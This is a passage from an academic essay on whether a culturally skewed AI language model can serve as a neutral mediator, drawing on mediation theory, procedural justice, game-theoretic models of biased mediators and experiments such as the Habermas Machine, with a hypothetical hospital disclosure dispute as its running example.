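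Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition exact. Let $s_A(y)$ and $s_B(y)$ be the approval that a text $y$ gets from each side. First discard every text that another text could improve on for one side at no cost to the other. The remaining texts form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The neutral text is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

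$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_A(y) - s_B(y) \right|$$

Suppose the two hospitals have equally large staffs, and everybody votes on three drafts.

| Draft | Side A approves | Side B approves | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient first, family informed the same day | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Patient chooses on admission who hears first | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Each doctor decides case by case | 60% | 60% | 60% |

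A simple count picks the top draft, which most of Side B rejects, while the procedure picks the middle one. The bottom draft has no gap at all, but the first step eliminates it because both sides like the middle draft better. Without that step, a text that everybody hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

In a negotiation, the standard favours whichever side is harder to please. If Side B's members approve only of drafts very close to their own position, the point of equal approval moves towards Side B, and a team that understood this could withhold approval on purpose. The result also depends on how people are sorted into sides. The young oncologist on Side B who wants patients to hear first would count with Side B if people are sorted by team, but with Side A if they are sorted by opinion. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their opinion on the issue, which works for a national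 survey but is awkward when people negotiate as teams.

### What a value lean does to each standard

| Standard | Effect of a value lean | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | None | A lean is not an interest |
| No view | Rules it out, if the lean covers the issue | Consistently favouring one answer amounts to a view |
| Impartial treatment | Threatens it | Time limits are safe, but choosing what to ask and what to press involves judgement |
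| Equidistance | Threatens it | One side's case may seem to need less explaining |
| Neutrality of effect | Threatens it | Any influence is likelier to run one way |
| Equal approval | Threatens it | Drafts may suit one side better |

The condition in the second row matters because a model's place on the value map doesn't show whether it leans toward one side on who should hear a diagnosis. If it does, instructing it to "be neutral" can't make it meet the strict standard, though it could still keep its view out of the talks.

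The strongest evidence that a model's lean can threaten equal approval without ruling it out comes from the experiment by Stray and colleagues. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Participants first gave their own position and didn't know which model had written the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.72 with the more liberal side and 0.60 with the more conservative side, the widest gap of the five models tested. The researchers then told the same model to write a short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Those answers scored 0.69 and 0.68. They also came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, far more often than any other kind of answer.

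One instruction nearly closed the gap for the model that leaned furthest. Grok 4.1's ordinary answers show that balance alone is not enough. They had almost no gap on average (0.61 and 0.60), but were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue in twenty. For the rest, another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

This is good news for a leaning mediator, but it has limits. An answer can give each side its own paragraph, but a hospital rule has to specify who hears first. Approving of an answer is also a much smaller commitment than agreeing to live by a rule. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval compared with an answer that took their side. All the participants lived in the United States, so the gaps were between political camps within one country. Nobody has shown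 that the same instruction works as well when the two sides come from different cultures and the model understands one of them less well.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true political neutrality, meaning the absence of bias, is neither feasible nor always desirable. It borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. That idea fits most of the table. For example, a gap in approval can shrink from 0.12 to 0.01, and parties might reasonably accept the smaller gap but not the larger one.

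### Mediators whom people trust because they are involved

All of this assumes that a mediator ought to be neutral in some sense. Many societies have preferred mediators who are plainly not detached. Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, studied talks in Nicaragua between the Sandinista government and Indian leaders from the Atlantic coast. The mediators who mattered came from within the conflict. People accepted them because of *confianza*, a trust based on personal connections that began before the talks and continued after them. Wehr and Lederach call such a mediator an "insider-partial", in contrast to the "outsider-neutral" familiar in post-industrial societies. In *Conflict Management in Other Countries*, Lederach extends the point to the Middle East, where partiality meant being a trusted part of the network.

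The two hospital teams might therefore start by disagreeing about the mediator. Katsoris cites work suggesting that people from individualist cultures tend to want a trained professional with no undisclosed ties, while people from collectivist cultures worry less about impartiality and want somebody who knows the parties or their situation. If that holds here, Side A might consider a detached machine a safe choice, while Side B might see it as a stranger.

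Insider mediators seem to be effective. *Peace from the Inside* (Svensson and Lindgren, 2013) examined unarmed uprisings between 1970 and 2006 and found that insider-partial mediators significantly raised the chance of a negotiated agreement. Insiders tend to work on easier conflicts, which would inflate their success rate, but the effect remained after the study controlled for this.

Even if a mediator doesn't need to be detached from the parties, it should still treat them fairly. In *Regional Organisations and International Mediation*, Elgström, Bercovitch and Skau distinguish three kinds of partiality. A mediator may have closer ties to one side, favour that side during the talks, or favour it in the proposed settlement. Their main case is ECOWAS, the West African regional organization, which mediated in the civil wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Its closeness gave it contacts with every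 faction and a reason to persist. But its troops also fought the rebels, and its reputation for partiality hindered its mediation. Elgström and colleagues recommend "impartial insiders", who have ties but treat everybody fairly.

Very little of this helps a language model. According to Svensson, insiders are honest because they will go on living among the people they mediate between and can't risk lying or bluffing. A model won't have to face the hospital teams if their agreement fails. A cultural skew towards Side A doesn't make the model an insider there either. It may share some of Side A's vocabulary and assumptions, but nobody on Side A has worked alongside it.

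A mixed team is more promising. Wehr and Lederach recommend combining insiders with outsiders, because insiders bring knowledge and continuity while outsiders bring distance. For the hospitals, a senior nurse who has worked in both places could lead the talks, and a model could take the statements and write the drafts. Both sides would trust the nurse, who could also correct the model when it misinterprets Side B.

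### Bad news from a biased mediator

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argues that bias can make a mediator more believable. The full argument is in *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), a working paper that became a 2003 article of the same name. The paper is about wars, but the mechanism applies easily to the hospitals. Side A has to choose between insisting on its rule and making a concession. The mediator has sounded out Side B and has an idea whether it would give in or walk out. Side A must then decide whether to believe the mediator's report.

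Let $h$ be the chance that Side B would give in, $g$ what Side A gains if insisting works, and $c$ what a breakdown costs the mediator. Let $m$ be how much the mediator cares about Side A's gains, so that a mediator with no preference between the rules has $m = 0$. In the simplest case of Kydd's model, Side A either concedes fully or not at all, and a breakdown leaves it no better off than conceding, even before the costs. The mediator then benefits from encouraging Side A to insist only if

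$$h \cdot m \cdot g > (1 - h) \cdot c$$

With $m = 0$ the left side is zero, so the condition never holds. A mediator who only wants an agreement will always warn that Side B is about to walk out, whether or not that is true. Side A can work this out and will ignore the warning. A mediator who cares about Side A's gains would tell it to insist if that had a good chance of success, so Side A has reason to listen when that mediator advises a concession.

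Too much bias also makes the message unreliable. Suppose $g = 0.2$, $c = 0.3$, and the mediator puts the chance that Side B will give in at either 80% or 20%. At 80%, the mediator truthfully encourages Side A only if $m$ is above 0.375. At 20%, a mediator with $m$ above 6 would encourage Side A anyway. When $m$ is between 0.375 and 6, the mediator has a reason to tell the truth in both cases.

Kydd opens with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. General Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was telling the truth, but he sympathized with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose country was friendly with Serbia, persuaded Slobodan Milošević to accept a deal over Kosovo by warning of a NATO ground invasion. The contrast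 is suggestive, but Milošević had also been under bombardment for about three months. Neither mediator was neutral, so the cases don't test the theory's surprising claim about neutral mediators.

Svensson's data on civil wars between 1989 and 2003 give broader support. Mediators biased towards the government were especially effective at securing settlements, and biased mediators in general did better at getting terms such as power-sharing and security guarantees included. But they succeeded partly because they protected their own side and could get it to agree, and a language model can't do either.

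Kydd also limits the result. Neutral mediators may be truthful if they have a reputation to protect, or if the parties share an uncertainty about the world rather than hide their intentions from each other. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) examines mediators who try to convince two sides that they can trust each other. Mediators who are biased towards one side or care only about cooperation are ineffective at this task, but a mediator with a moderate position of its own can succeed.

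The unwelcome half of this theory applies quite well to language models. A model has no interests, but it can be given instructions. Hale and Gratch told theirs to guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement. A model that pursued this goal above all else would be in the position of Kydd's mediator with $m = 0$. If it privately warned Side A that Side B was about to leave, Side A would have good reason to doubt the warning. Telling the model to be honest as well would help only if Side A believed that the instruction worked.

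This remedy does not work well for a language model. The bias Kydd has in mind requires Side A to know about it and count on it to govern what the mediator reports. A model whose values lean towards Side A does not meet that requirement, because Side A has little reason to count on the lean, given the evidence on how models behave. If a model were instructed to look after Side A's interests, Side A might give more weight to its advice to concede. But the model would then be Side A's adviser, and Side B would want an adviser of its own.

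Reputation might do more to keep a mediator honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic states are more credible mediators because their media are more likely to expose a deception, which deters lying. A public scandal would also hurt a developer whose model mediates thousands of disputes. But Kydd notes that if Side A concedes and the talks succeed, nobody ever learns whether the mediator's warning was true. With a model, if Side B agreed to open the log of its private sessions, the log could at least show whether Side B had said anything to support the warning. Even then, Side B might have been bluffing, knowing that the model would pass its words to Side A.

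Much of a mediator's work doesn't depend on such messages. The Habermas Machine shows everyone drafts, and their votes show what they will accept. It never reports that anybody is about to leave. When both teams are unsure about the same thing, such as how patients elsewhere have reacted to an admission form that asks who should be told first, they need an expert more than a friend. A model has no reason to slant the answer unless its instructions give it one, though its accuracy gap could still make the answer wrong.

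## The argument that a fair procedure is enough

A football referee may have supported one of the clubs since childhood and still apply the offside rule identically to both. One could defend a culturally skewed mediator in the same way, by separating the lean it has from the way it behaves. The argument runs as follows:

1. A mediator imposes nothing. Terms take effect only if both sides accept them.
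2. A mediator is neutral if it has no stake in the outcome and treats the parties by the same rules.
3. People can write such rules down, and a model can follow them whatever its own lean.

Therefore a culturally skewed model that follows the rules is a neutral mediator.

The conclusion doesn't strictly need the point about consent, but consent adds a safeguard. If the rules don't remove all of the model's skew, the side it harms can still refuse.

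### Susskind, Stulberg and the duty to get a good outcome

Mediators have argued since 1981 about whether a fair procedure is enough. Lawrence Susskind, a planning professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied environmental disputes, where an agreement often affects people who took no part in negotiating it. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981), he argued that mediators should be accountable for the result. He held that it should be fair and stable, protect people who were absent (including those not yet born), and achieve all the joint gains available. He thought some mediators might even need political clout to press holdouts.

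Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that mediators have no such duty, and that trying to secure a good outcome would spoil what mediation offers. He wrote that the mediator's neutrality "permits mediation to be an effective, principled dispute settlement procedure" (quoted in *Neutrality in 2020*).

The two met again on a 2011 panel, which was published as *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012). By then Susskind had four tests for a good outcome: the parties see it as fair, they reached it efficiently, it is stable, and it is wise. Stulberg accepts all but the last. Somebody has to decide what counts as wise, and a mediator with a duty to secure wise agreements can't be neutral about what the parties agree to.

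The defence of a skewed model depends on Stulberg being right about this. A lean towards individual choice will affect the mediator's judgement if it has to decide whether the hospitals' rule is wise, but might not affect the talks if the mediator only runs them.

Susskind's worry still applies to the hospitals, because the patients aren't part of the negotiation. Two teams of doctors could agree that each doctor decides case by case, and patients in both places might hate it. Stulberg would address this through the procedure. In one of his examples, government agencies want a mediator for a conflict over wolves that damage farmland, but want to exclude the farmers and the animal-protection groups. Stulberg would press the agencies on how they meant to represent everyone else, and would turn down the job if the exclusion were serious enough. Such a mediator is neutral about the result but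 has strong views about the process. The Habermas Machine works with whatever participants its operators give it, so it couldn't challenge an exclusion or turn down the job.

### Rawls and the three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In *perfect* procedural justice, people know independently what a fair result is and have a procedure that always produces it. For example, if two children should get equal slices of cake, one cuts and the other chooses first. *Imperfect* procedural justice also has an independent standard, but the procedure sometimes fails to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial can convict an innocent person. *Pure* procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely place fair bets, the result is fair whoever ends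 up with the money.

Stulberg puts mediation in the last group, provided that the process meets six conditions:

- The participants are capable of making their own decisions.
- Nobody can permanently sign away a fundamental freedom.
- The parties could make the terms public, so the deal doesn't depend on secretly breaking rules that everybody else follows.
- The people affected can take part and raise what matters to them.
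- They have some way to get adequate information.
- People with deeply opposed values can take part without first changing their views.

This idea is attractive in disputes between cultures, where the parties often disagree about what a good outcome is. Side A would judge a disclosure rule by whether it respects the patient's right to know, and Side B by whether it lets the family carry out its duties. An outside test would have to favour one of these standards or use a third, whereas a pure procedure avoids that choice.

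However, it also removes any way of checking the result, so the result is fair only if the procedure is. Bets with loaded dice aren't fair even if all the players throw the same dice by the same rules. When a model writes the drafts, its drafting habits are part of the procedure, much as the weighting of the dice is. Stulberg would probably agree, since his claim that the outcomes are just depends on the mediator being neutral about them in both principle and conduct.

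The conditions may also have a cultural lean. In a footnote, Stulberg grants that critics could call the underlying values "Western" and individualistic, and says that an answer is possible but would take too long to give there. The hospitals show why an answer is needed. Suppose the network agrees that the people affected should take part. Inviting patients to speak for themselves would adopt Side A's view of who speaks for a patient, and inviting families to speak for them would adopt Side B's, so the choice of participants would partly settle the dispute.

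Stulberg's own examples show that expectations about who takes part in mediation vary between countries. In a Paris Metro strike, a mediator might quickly ask whether passengers and local businesses should join the talks. In the American basketball lockout of 2011, the club owners and players would have rejected this, because American labour law limits bargaining to the employer and the employees' representative. Two parties from different countries could each consider their own country's arrangement the obviously fair one.

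### Why people accept fair procedures

Psychologists have found that people care about procedures partly for their own sake. In the 1970s John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran experiments with simulated trials. Both winners and losers generally thought a trial was fairer when each side presented its own case than when a court-appointed investigator presented the evidence for them. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts for a 1990 book on why people obey the law. Whether they saw these authorities as legitimate depended more on whether the authorities had acted fairly than on whether the result was good for them.

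Mediation should do well by this standard, since the parties tell their own story and control the decision. Side B might accept a rule it doesn't much like if it had a real hearing. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a group statement from the Habermas Machine because they see it as the product of a fair process, even if they don't fully agree with it.

But this research explains why people accept outcomes, and accepting an outcome doesn't make the procedure neutral. A polite model that gives both sides equal time could win Side B's trust and still write drafts that favour Side A. Side B might then read those drafts less carefully than it would read a stranger's.

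### How AI mediators have performed

The results from the Habermas Machine are the best evidence that a model can mediate by fair rules. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six in the United Kingdom and randomly chose one member of each group as the human mediator. These amateurs had some training and could earn a generous bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The other five members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

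The machine's statements were longer than the amateurs', at about 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate set of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the group's opinions fairly or included the minority view. So the machine's statements were more popular, but there is no sign that they were fairer to the group.

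The team also measured how much influence each side of a disagreement had on the text. They used a separate language model to turn every opinion and statement into a list of numbers, and from these they calculated where each text stood on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then modelled the position $g$ of a group statement as a weighted average of the members' positions $o_i$:

$$g \approx \sum_i w_i \, o_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

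The minority's share of influence is the sum of its members' weights $w_i$. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their share of influence on the first statements was also 0.29. After everybody had written critiques, it rose to 0.36. People preferred the revised statements to the first ones in about two thirds of cases, so giving dissenters more weight doesn't seem to have reduced support for the machine's statements much.

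A mediator that leans one way might also pull people towards its own side. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, they found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support grew for easier entry for asylum seekers (from 39% to 51%), reducing the number of people in prison (from 60% to 75%), a higher minimum wage, reaching net zero emissions, and encouraging national pride (from 42% to 57%).

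Four of those five shifts are in a direction that many people would call liberal. A model with a liberal lean might produce this pattern, but so might discussion, if it tends to move people that way. To tell the two apart, the researchers calculated how often the machine's statements fell on the "agree" side of a group's median opinion, and checked whether this predicted how many members moved to that side. They found no significant link (estimate 0.11, standard error 0.07).

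This is reassuring, though one assembly is a small sample and the estimate was slightly positive. The test also covers only one kind of bias. It would miss a statement that falls halfway between "agree" and "disagree" but describes the issue entirely in one side's terms.

In an experiment published in September 2026, Hale and Gratch had 164 Americans play the seller in live versions of the basketball-jersey dispute, with GPT-4o as the customer.

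| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with somebody walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI mediator failed least often, but the differences could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.53$). Its effect on mood was clearer. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages, scored from 0 to 1 by another language model, fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after, while human mediators made no significant difference. Those scores matched human judgements moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear.

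Neither experiment had a model mediate between parties from different cultures. Tessler and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would apply to other groups, though they see nothing distinctively British in them. But Hale and Gratch warn that language models may take an overly Western perspective, which could worsen outcomes in disputes between cultures.

### How much consent protects the parties

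A mediator can't force terms on anybody, and people in the jersey experiment used their freedom to refuse. Even with the AI mediator, nearly half of the disputes ended with somebody walking away. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Just how important is neutrality in mediation* concludes that mediators don't need the strict neutrality of a judge, because the parties are free to refuse terms and they devise the agreement themselves. But that reasoning is weaker for a mediator like the Habermas Machine, which writes every proposal.

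A side accepts a draft if it prefers that draft to having no agreement. Let $u_A(x)$ and $u_B(x)$ be the value of draft $x$ to each side, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ the value of a breakdown. Both sides will sign if

$$u_A(x) > d_A \quad \text{and} \quad u_B(x) > d_B$$

Suppose each hospital team values a breakdown in talks at 20 points out of 100. A draft in which the patient hears first and the family hears the same day is worth 80 to Side A and 30 to Side B, while a draft in which patients choose on admission is worth 60 to both. Both teams would sign either draft, since both are better than a breakdown. If a culturally skewed model offers only drafts of the first kind, and Side B doesn't think of the alternative, Side B will voluntarily sign one of them and get 30 points instead of 60 because of the model's skew.

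Consent therefore protects Side B only against drafts that are worse than a breakdown, and the protection weakens as a breakdown becomes worse for Side B. If the network threatened to close one of Side B's wards unless the talks succeeded, a breakdown might be worth only 5 points to Side B, and it would then sign a draft worth 10. In the jersey experiment, a seller who walked away lost a bonus of at most three dollars.

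Real disputants are often under more pressure than that. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, Mayer (2012) observes that people settle for mediation largely because the alternatives are slow, expensive, uncertain or intimidating. Some come to mediation through a court, and Welsh (2012) describes evidence that has raised concerns about whether court-connected mediation is still a meaningful and voluntary way to resolve disputes.

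Stulberg cares about the parties' freedom as much as anyone in this debate, but he doesn't accept their consent as a defence of a mediator who pushes a favourite solution. Such a mediator can always point out that the parties were free to reject it, and Stulberg replies that this would excuse almost any conduct.

### Whether the same rules make a mediator neutral

Having no stake and applying the same rules to everybody are only two of the things people mean by neutrality. A model could satisfy both and still understand Side A better than Side B, or write drafts that Side A likes more. Anyone who calls that model neutral has to explain why only these two standards should count.

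One practical reason is that an outsider can check for a conflict of interest or compare speaking times, but would find it much harder to measure whether a mediator understood both sides equally well. Many mediators also seem reluctant to go beyond even-handed treatment. *Mediator Neutrality and the Fair Settlement of Disputes* (Chalkey and Green, 2016) cites a survey of 86 mediators in which 73% said that the need to address a power imbalance definitely did not justify departing from neutrality.

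Mediators may not do what they say in surveys, though. In another study that Chalkey and Green cite, researchers interviewed 21 experienced mediators and concluded that mediators often steer parties towards a fair settlement covertly, for example by asking tactical questions. Chalkey and Green think that mediation falls short of pure procedural justice, and that mediators should intervene to make up for it.

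Identical treatment also disadvantages whichever side the model understands less well. Chalkey and Green relay the point that equal time can favour the party whose position is easier to grasp. Side A's doctors might only have to mention "autonomy", while Side B's could spend half their time explaining why telling the family first doesn't deceive the patient.

Even Stulberg, who would be expected to support the argument, rejects this definition of neutrality, and the case of the tenant with the white walls shows why. The obvious fix is to add that the mediator must not favour any outcome. The question is then whether a model that leans towards certain values can reliably follow that instruction.

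### What the rules leave open

Rules can remove some sources of bias completely. Chalkey and Green report a study of mediation sessions in which the party that spoke first set the terms of the eventual settlement in more than 80% of cases. A mediator who always called on Side A first would give it a large advantage, but the teams can prevent this by tossing a coin or choosing the order themselves. The same goes for word limits, voting rules and access to the drafts. A model will follow these rules whatever its answers on a values survey, and probably more consistently than a tired human would.

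Other parts of the job require judgement. A rule can tell the mediator to summarize both sides fairly, but it can't supply the sentences. Consider two compromises for the hospitals:

- "Patients hear first unless they have asked the doctor to tell their family."
- "Families hear first unless the patient has asked to be told directly."

Each draft gives patients a choice and mentions the family, so a model told to propose a balanced compromise could offer either. But many patients will never express a preference, and for them the first draft has the same effect as Side A's rule and the second has the same effect as Side B's. A model that leans toward Side A could pick the first draft every time without breaking its instructions. The sections on framing, summarizing and choosing common ground cover the evidence that such choices carry values.

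The jersey experiment gives a sense of how much the rules leave open. Hale and Gratch gave the human mediators and the AI the same written instructions on when to step in, though they also told the AI to be neutral and to aim for a voluntary agreement. Both stepped in about equally often, 7.1 times per dispute for the AI and 6.2 for the humans. But the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. Some of this gap may be due to skill, since the humans were novices, but Hale and Gratch think the AI may naturally be closer to an evaluative mediator than to a facilitative one.

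The Habermas Machine has a similar gap between its rules and its results. Its aggregation rule counts every ballot equally, but the preference predictor fills in the ballots. Tessler and colleagues compare an inaccurate prediction to a confusing ballot paper, and note that the predictor may be less accurate for people unlike those in its training data, who were all from the United Kingdom. If it makes more mistakes about Side B's doctors, more of their ballots will be wrong, even though every ballot counts equally.

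A good instruction can still make a skewed model more even-handed. In the American experiment on political neutrality, telling GPT-5.4 to write from each side's perspective nearly closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval of what it wrote. But establishing that the instruction had worked required ratings from both sides, because its wording alone could not show this.

### Human mediators have cultures too

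A defender of the model can point out that no human mediator grew up outside all cultures either. Chalkey and Green collect several arguments that mediators can't detach themselves from their own values, including some they aren't aware of. Mayer, an experienced mediator, admits that stepping aside whenever one party seemed more sympathetic would leave very little work. Mediators who try to correct for their sympathy sometimes do too much for the party they like less and are unfair to the other. Mayer considers neutrality worth aiming for but impossible to achieve fully. If people accept human mediators who aren't fully neutral, it seems arbitrary to reject a model for being culturally skewed.

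That is a good answer to anyone who demands a mediator with no lean. It is less convincing across many disputes. Human mediators lean in different directions, so some of their biases cancel out, but a single widely used model brings the same lean to every dispute it mediates.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes like the one between the hospitals, half would end closer to Side A's position under a perfectly neutral mediator. A mediator who leans towards Side A raises the chance of that result to 60%, and one who leans towards Side B lowers it to 40%. If human mediators are evenly split, about 500 disputes end closer to Side A's position. If seven in ten of them lean towards Side A, about 540 do. If one model that leans towards Side A mediates them all, about 600 do. Nobody in any single dispute could tell that something was wrong, because a result in Side A's favour would be ordinary.

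These numbers are invented, and the strength of the objection depends on facts that nobody has measured. If almost all professional mediators had similar training and values, replacing them with a model would change little. The lean might also be much smaller in mediation than in surveys, because models' stated values are only weakly linked to the advice they give.

The parties also have more choice among human mediators than among models. Side B can reject a human mediator over their background and ask for another. It can also reject a model, but the next one may not be very different. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the value map, including the Chinese ones, were in its self-expressive half.

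On the other hand, a bias that repeats is easier to find. A human mediator handles a given dispute only once, so nobody can know how it would have gone if the two sides had swapped places. Before the real talks begin, the hospitals could run the same opening statements through a model a thousand times in either order and count how often its drafts favour each side.

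## Framing the dispute and setting the goal of mediation

Counting drafts would miss one kind of bias, because the mediator says what the talks are about before the first draft exists. This is *framing*: settling what a dispute is about and in which words people will discuss it. Suppose the model has read both hospital teams' statements and has to open the talks. It could write either of these:

> "We are here to agree on how both hospitals will respect a patient's right to know the diagnosis, and on when, if ever, the family may hear first."

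> "We are here to agree on how both hospitals will help families care for a gravely ill relative, and on when, if ever, a doctor may tell the patient alone."

Both openings are polite, mention patients and families, and propose nothing. But the first, like the heading "patient autonomy and its exceptions", leaves Side B to argue for exceptions. Side B's doctors must show which patients would be harmed by hearing their diagnosis first, who would judge that, and how they would stop relatives from hiding a diagnosis permanently. Side A doesn't have to show anything, and if the teams can't agree on any exceptions, patients hear first.

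Under the second opening, Side A has to justify its position, so its doctors must explain why a frightened person should get such news alone. Side B no longer needs to prove that anyone would be harmed, since few people think a family needs a medical reason to look after a relative.

The opening also changes how people interpret the same facts. A son who waits two weeks before telling his mother seems to be withholding information under the first opening and choosing the right moment under the second. The nurse on Side A saw an abrupt disclosure go badly, which seems to show one doctor's poor technique under the first opening and a bad rule under the second.

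A shorter label such as "First conversation", the kind of entry Kuhl recommends, helps because it favours neither team. But a mediator needs more than two words to run talks, and even the network's own question of who hears first assumes that one person hears before another. It leaves out telling the patient and a relative together, which might suit the nurse best. Kuhl's mediator asks the teams whether the list of issues is complete, but this may not reveal that every entry is in one side's words.

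### Whose story sets the terms

*Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) draws on more than thirty taped sessions from community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and on interviews with fifteen mediators. When asked about neutrality, the mediators talked about justice, power and the parties' hidden agendas. They wanted some standard of fairness but couldn't name one. Several connected neutrality with "empowerment", but when the interviewers pressed them on what that meant, they went back to the same three topics.

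Cobb and Rifkin assumed that neutrality is something mediators do, or fail to do, in managing the parties' stories, rather than a trait they have. In 24 of 30 cases, the second person to speak simply denied or refuted the first person's story. Someone who spends their turn answering charges has little chance to come across as a reasonable person with a case of their own. Cobb and Rifkin use "consensus" to mean the language in which people conduct a conflict. In that sense, two people who disagree about everything can still have a consensus, even if only one of them chose the terms they argue in.

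The count covers replies, not settlements, and it doesn't prove that going second caused the trouble. If the person with the complaint usually speaks first, the other person will usually deny it, whatever the mediator does. The count is still relevant to the hospitals. They can toss a coin to decide which team speaks first, but the mediator speaks before either team.

In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb (1997) traced what happened to stories about violence in thirty mediation sessions taped for the research. People told these stories in the language of rights, saying that somebody had wronged them and owed them something. In 80% of the sessions where such stories came up, the discussion then moved to needs and what each person might exchange to meet them, and by the end people no longer spoke of a victim or of anyone to blame.

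Cobb's explanation is that mediation has its own morality, a "second-order" code that treats all the parties' moral codes as legitimate. A person who thinks some conduct is wrong can't argue that under this code, so mediation tends to erase any morality that competes with it. The 80% figure depends on Cobb's reading of the transcripts and on a broad definition of violence that covers mental as well as physical harm. The disputants were mostly white and middle class, and all but one of the mediators were white. The sessions therefore provide little evidence about disputes between cultures, but they suggest that framing can put people at a disadvantage even when everyone involved has a similar background.

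In the diagnosis case, a shift from rights to needs would hurt Side A. If a mediator asks what need lies behind the right to know, Side A might answer "information" or "time to prepare", and a family could meet both needs without the doctor speaking to the patient first. A manual that teaches mediators to turn rights into needs therefore favours Side B. A model trained on such manuals might repeat that error and also favour Side A by framing the dispute as one of patient autonomy. There is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

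In earlier work, Cobb also proposed a remedy, which the Interaction Institute for Social Change's *Power and Narrative in Groups and Meetings* describes as "circularizing" the narrative so that it includes everybody's contribution. The hospitals could partly do this with little effort by having each team write its own opening sentence and the model read out both.

### Whether the standard method belongs to one culture

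Most mediators use the interest-based method, which Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized in *Getting to Yes* (1981). The mediator asks people to set aside their demands and say what they need, work on the problem instead of attacking each other, list options, and judge those options by objective standards. A chatbot asked to mediate will probably do much the same, because it was trained on the same manuals.

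Winslade (2006), in *Mediation with a Focus on Discursive Positioning*, argues that this method, too, reflects one particular cultural viewpoint, and cites indigenous critics who object to its Western idea of the individual. Harper (2006), in *Mediator as Peacemaker*, says it assumes people are autonomous, self-contained and motivated mainly by self-interest. Someone who thinks of a diagnosis as happening to a family would find it odd to be asked about their own interests separately from everyone else's.

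*Cross-Cultural Issues in Community Mediation* (Barsky, 2000) tests the method's assumptions on quarrels between religious and secular neighbours in Israel. The method requires objective standards, but a religious neighbour may take Jewish law as the standard, while a secular one won't. It also requires people to separate the person from the problem, but each neighbour may see the other as part of a powerful group that oppresses people like them, which makes the person part of the problem. Finally, the method moves through fixed stages. Some people see a conflict more as a spider's web than as a series of stages, and halfway through the search for solutions they may ask to go back to how the mediator defined the issue, which will exasperate a mediator who thinks in stages. The Habermas Machine doesn't allow this return, since participants can criticize its statement but can't have the question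 redefined.

In *Mediation, power, and cultural difference*, Brigg (2003) argues that Western mediators typically see conflict as destructive, while many non-Western traditions give it a productive role. Brigg also argues that mediators' techniques lead people to follow Western norms about conflict and the self, but calls these findings indicative rather than comprehensive.

Lederach made a similar criticism of how people teach mediation. In *Preparing for Peace* (1995), he distinguished a prescriptive approach, in which an expert brings a finished method, from an elicitive one, in which the trainer first finds out how people already handle conflict and helps them build on that. Loode's *Navigating the Unchartered Waters of Cross-Cultural Conflict Resolution Education* (2011) describes a case in Australia where the prescriptive approach went wrong. A foreign student couldn't play his part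 in an exercise about a tree hanging over a fence, because the script had the neighbours go to a mediation centre. In his country, everyone would have lost face if an outsider had been brought in, and a relative or a neighbour from the same street would have led the discussion.

In the other example, Loode told senior members of Aboriginal organizations that they would be "voting" on the most important ideas, and met an icy silence. One of them explained that the word stood for a white man's process and centuries of oppression. The group then redesigned the exercise. They named their choices aloud instead of casting secret ballots, discussed them, let the software compute a ranking, and discussed that too before agreeing that it reflected their consensus. This is encouraging for a system like the Habermas Machine, because the group accepted the software's calculation. But the Habermas Machine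 has people write and rank in private, and those were the parts this group changed.

Defenders of mediation reply that the method can adapt. Barsky describes mediators who hold meetings in people's homes or allow more time for strong feelings. Others follow Lederach and build a new process with the community, which takes much longer. Defenders also argue that local methods aren't neutral either. Barsky warns against romanticizing these methods, because some of them subordinate women or restrict individuals' freedom to decide. If the hospitals used a custom in which senior doctors spoke for everybody, the young oncologist on Side B might never get to speak.

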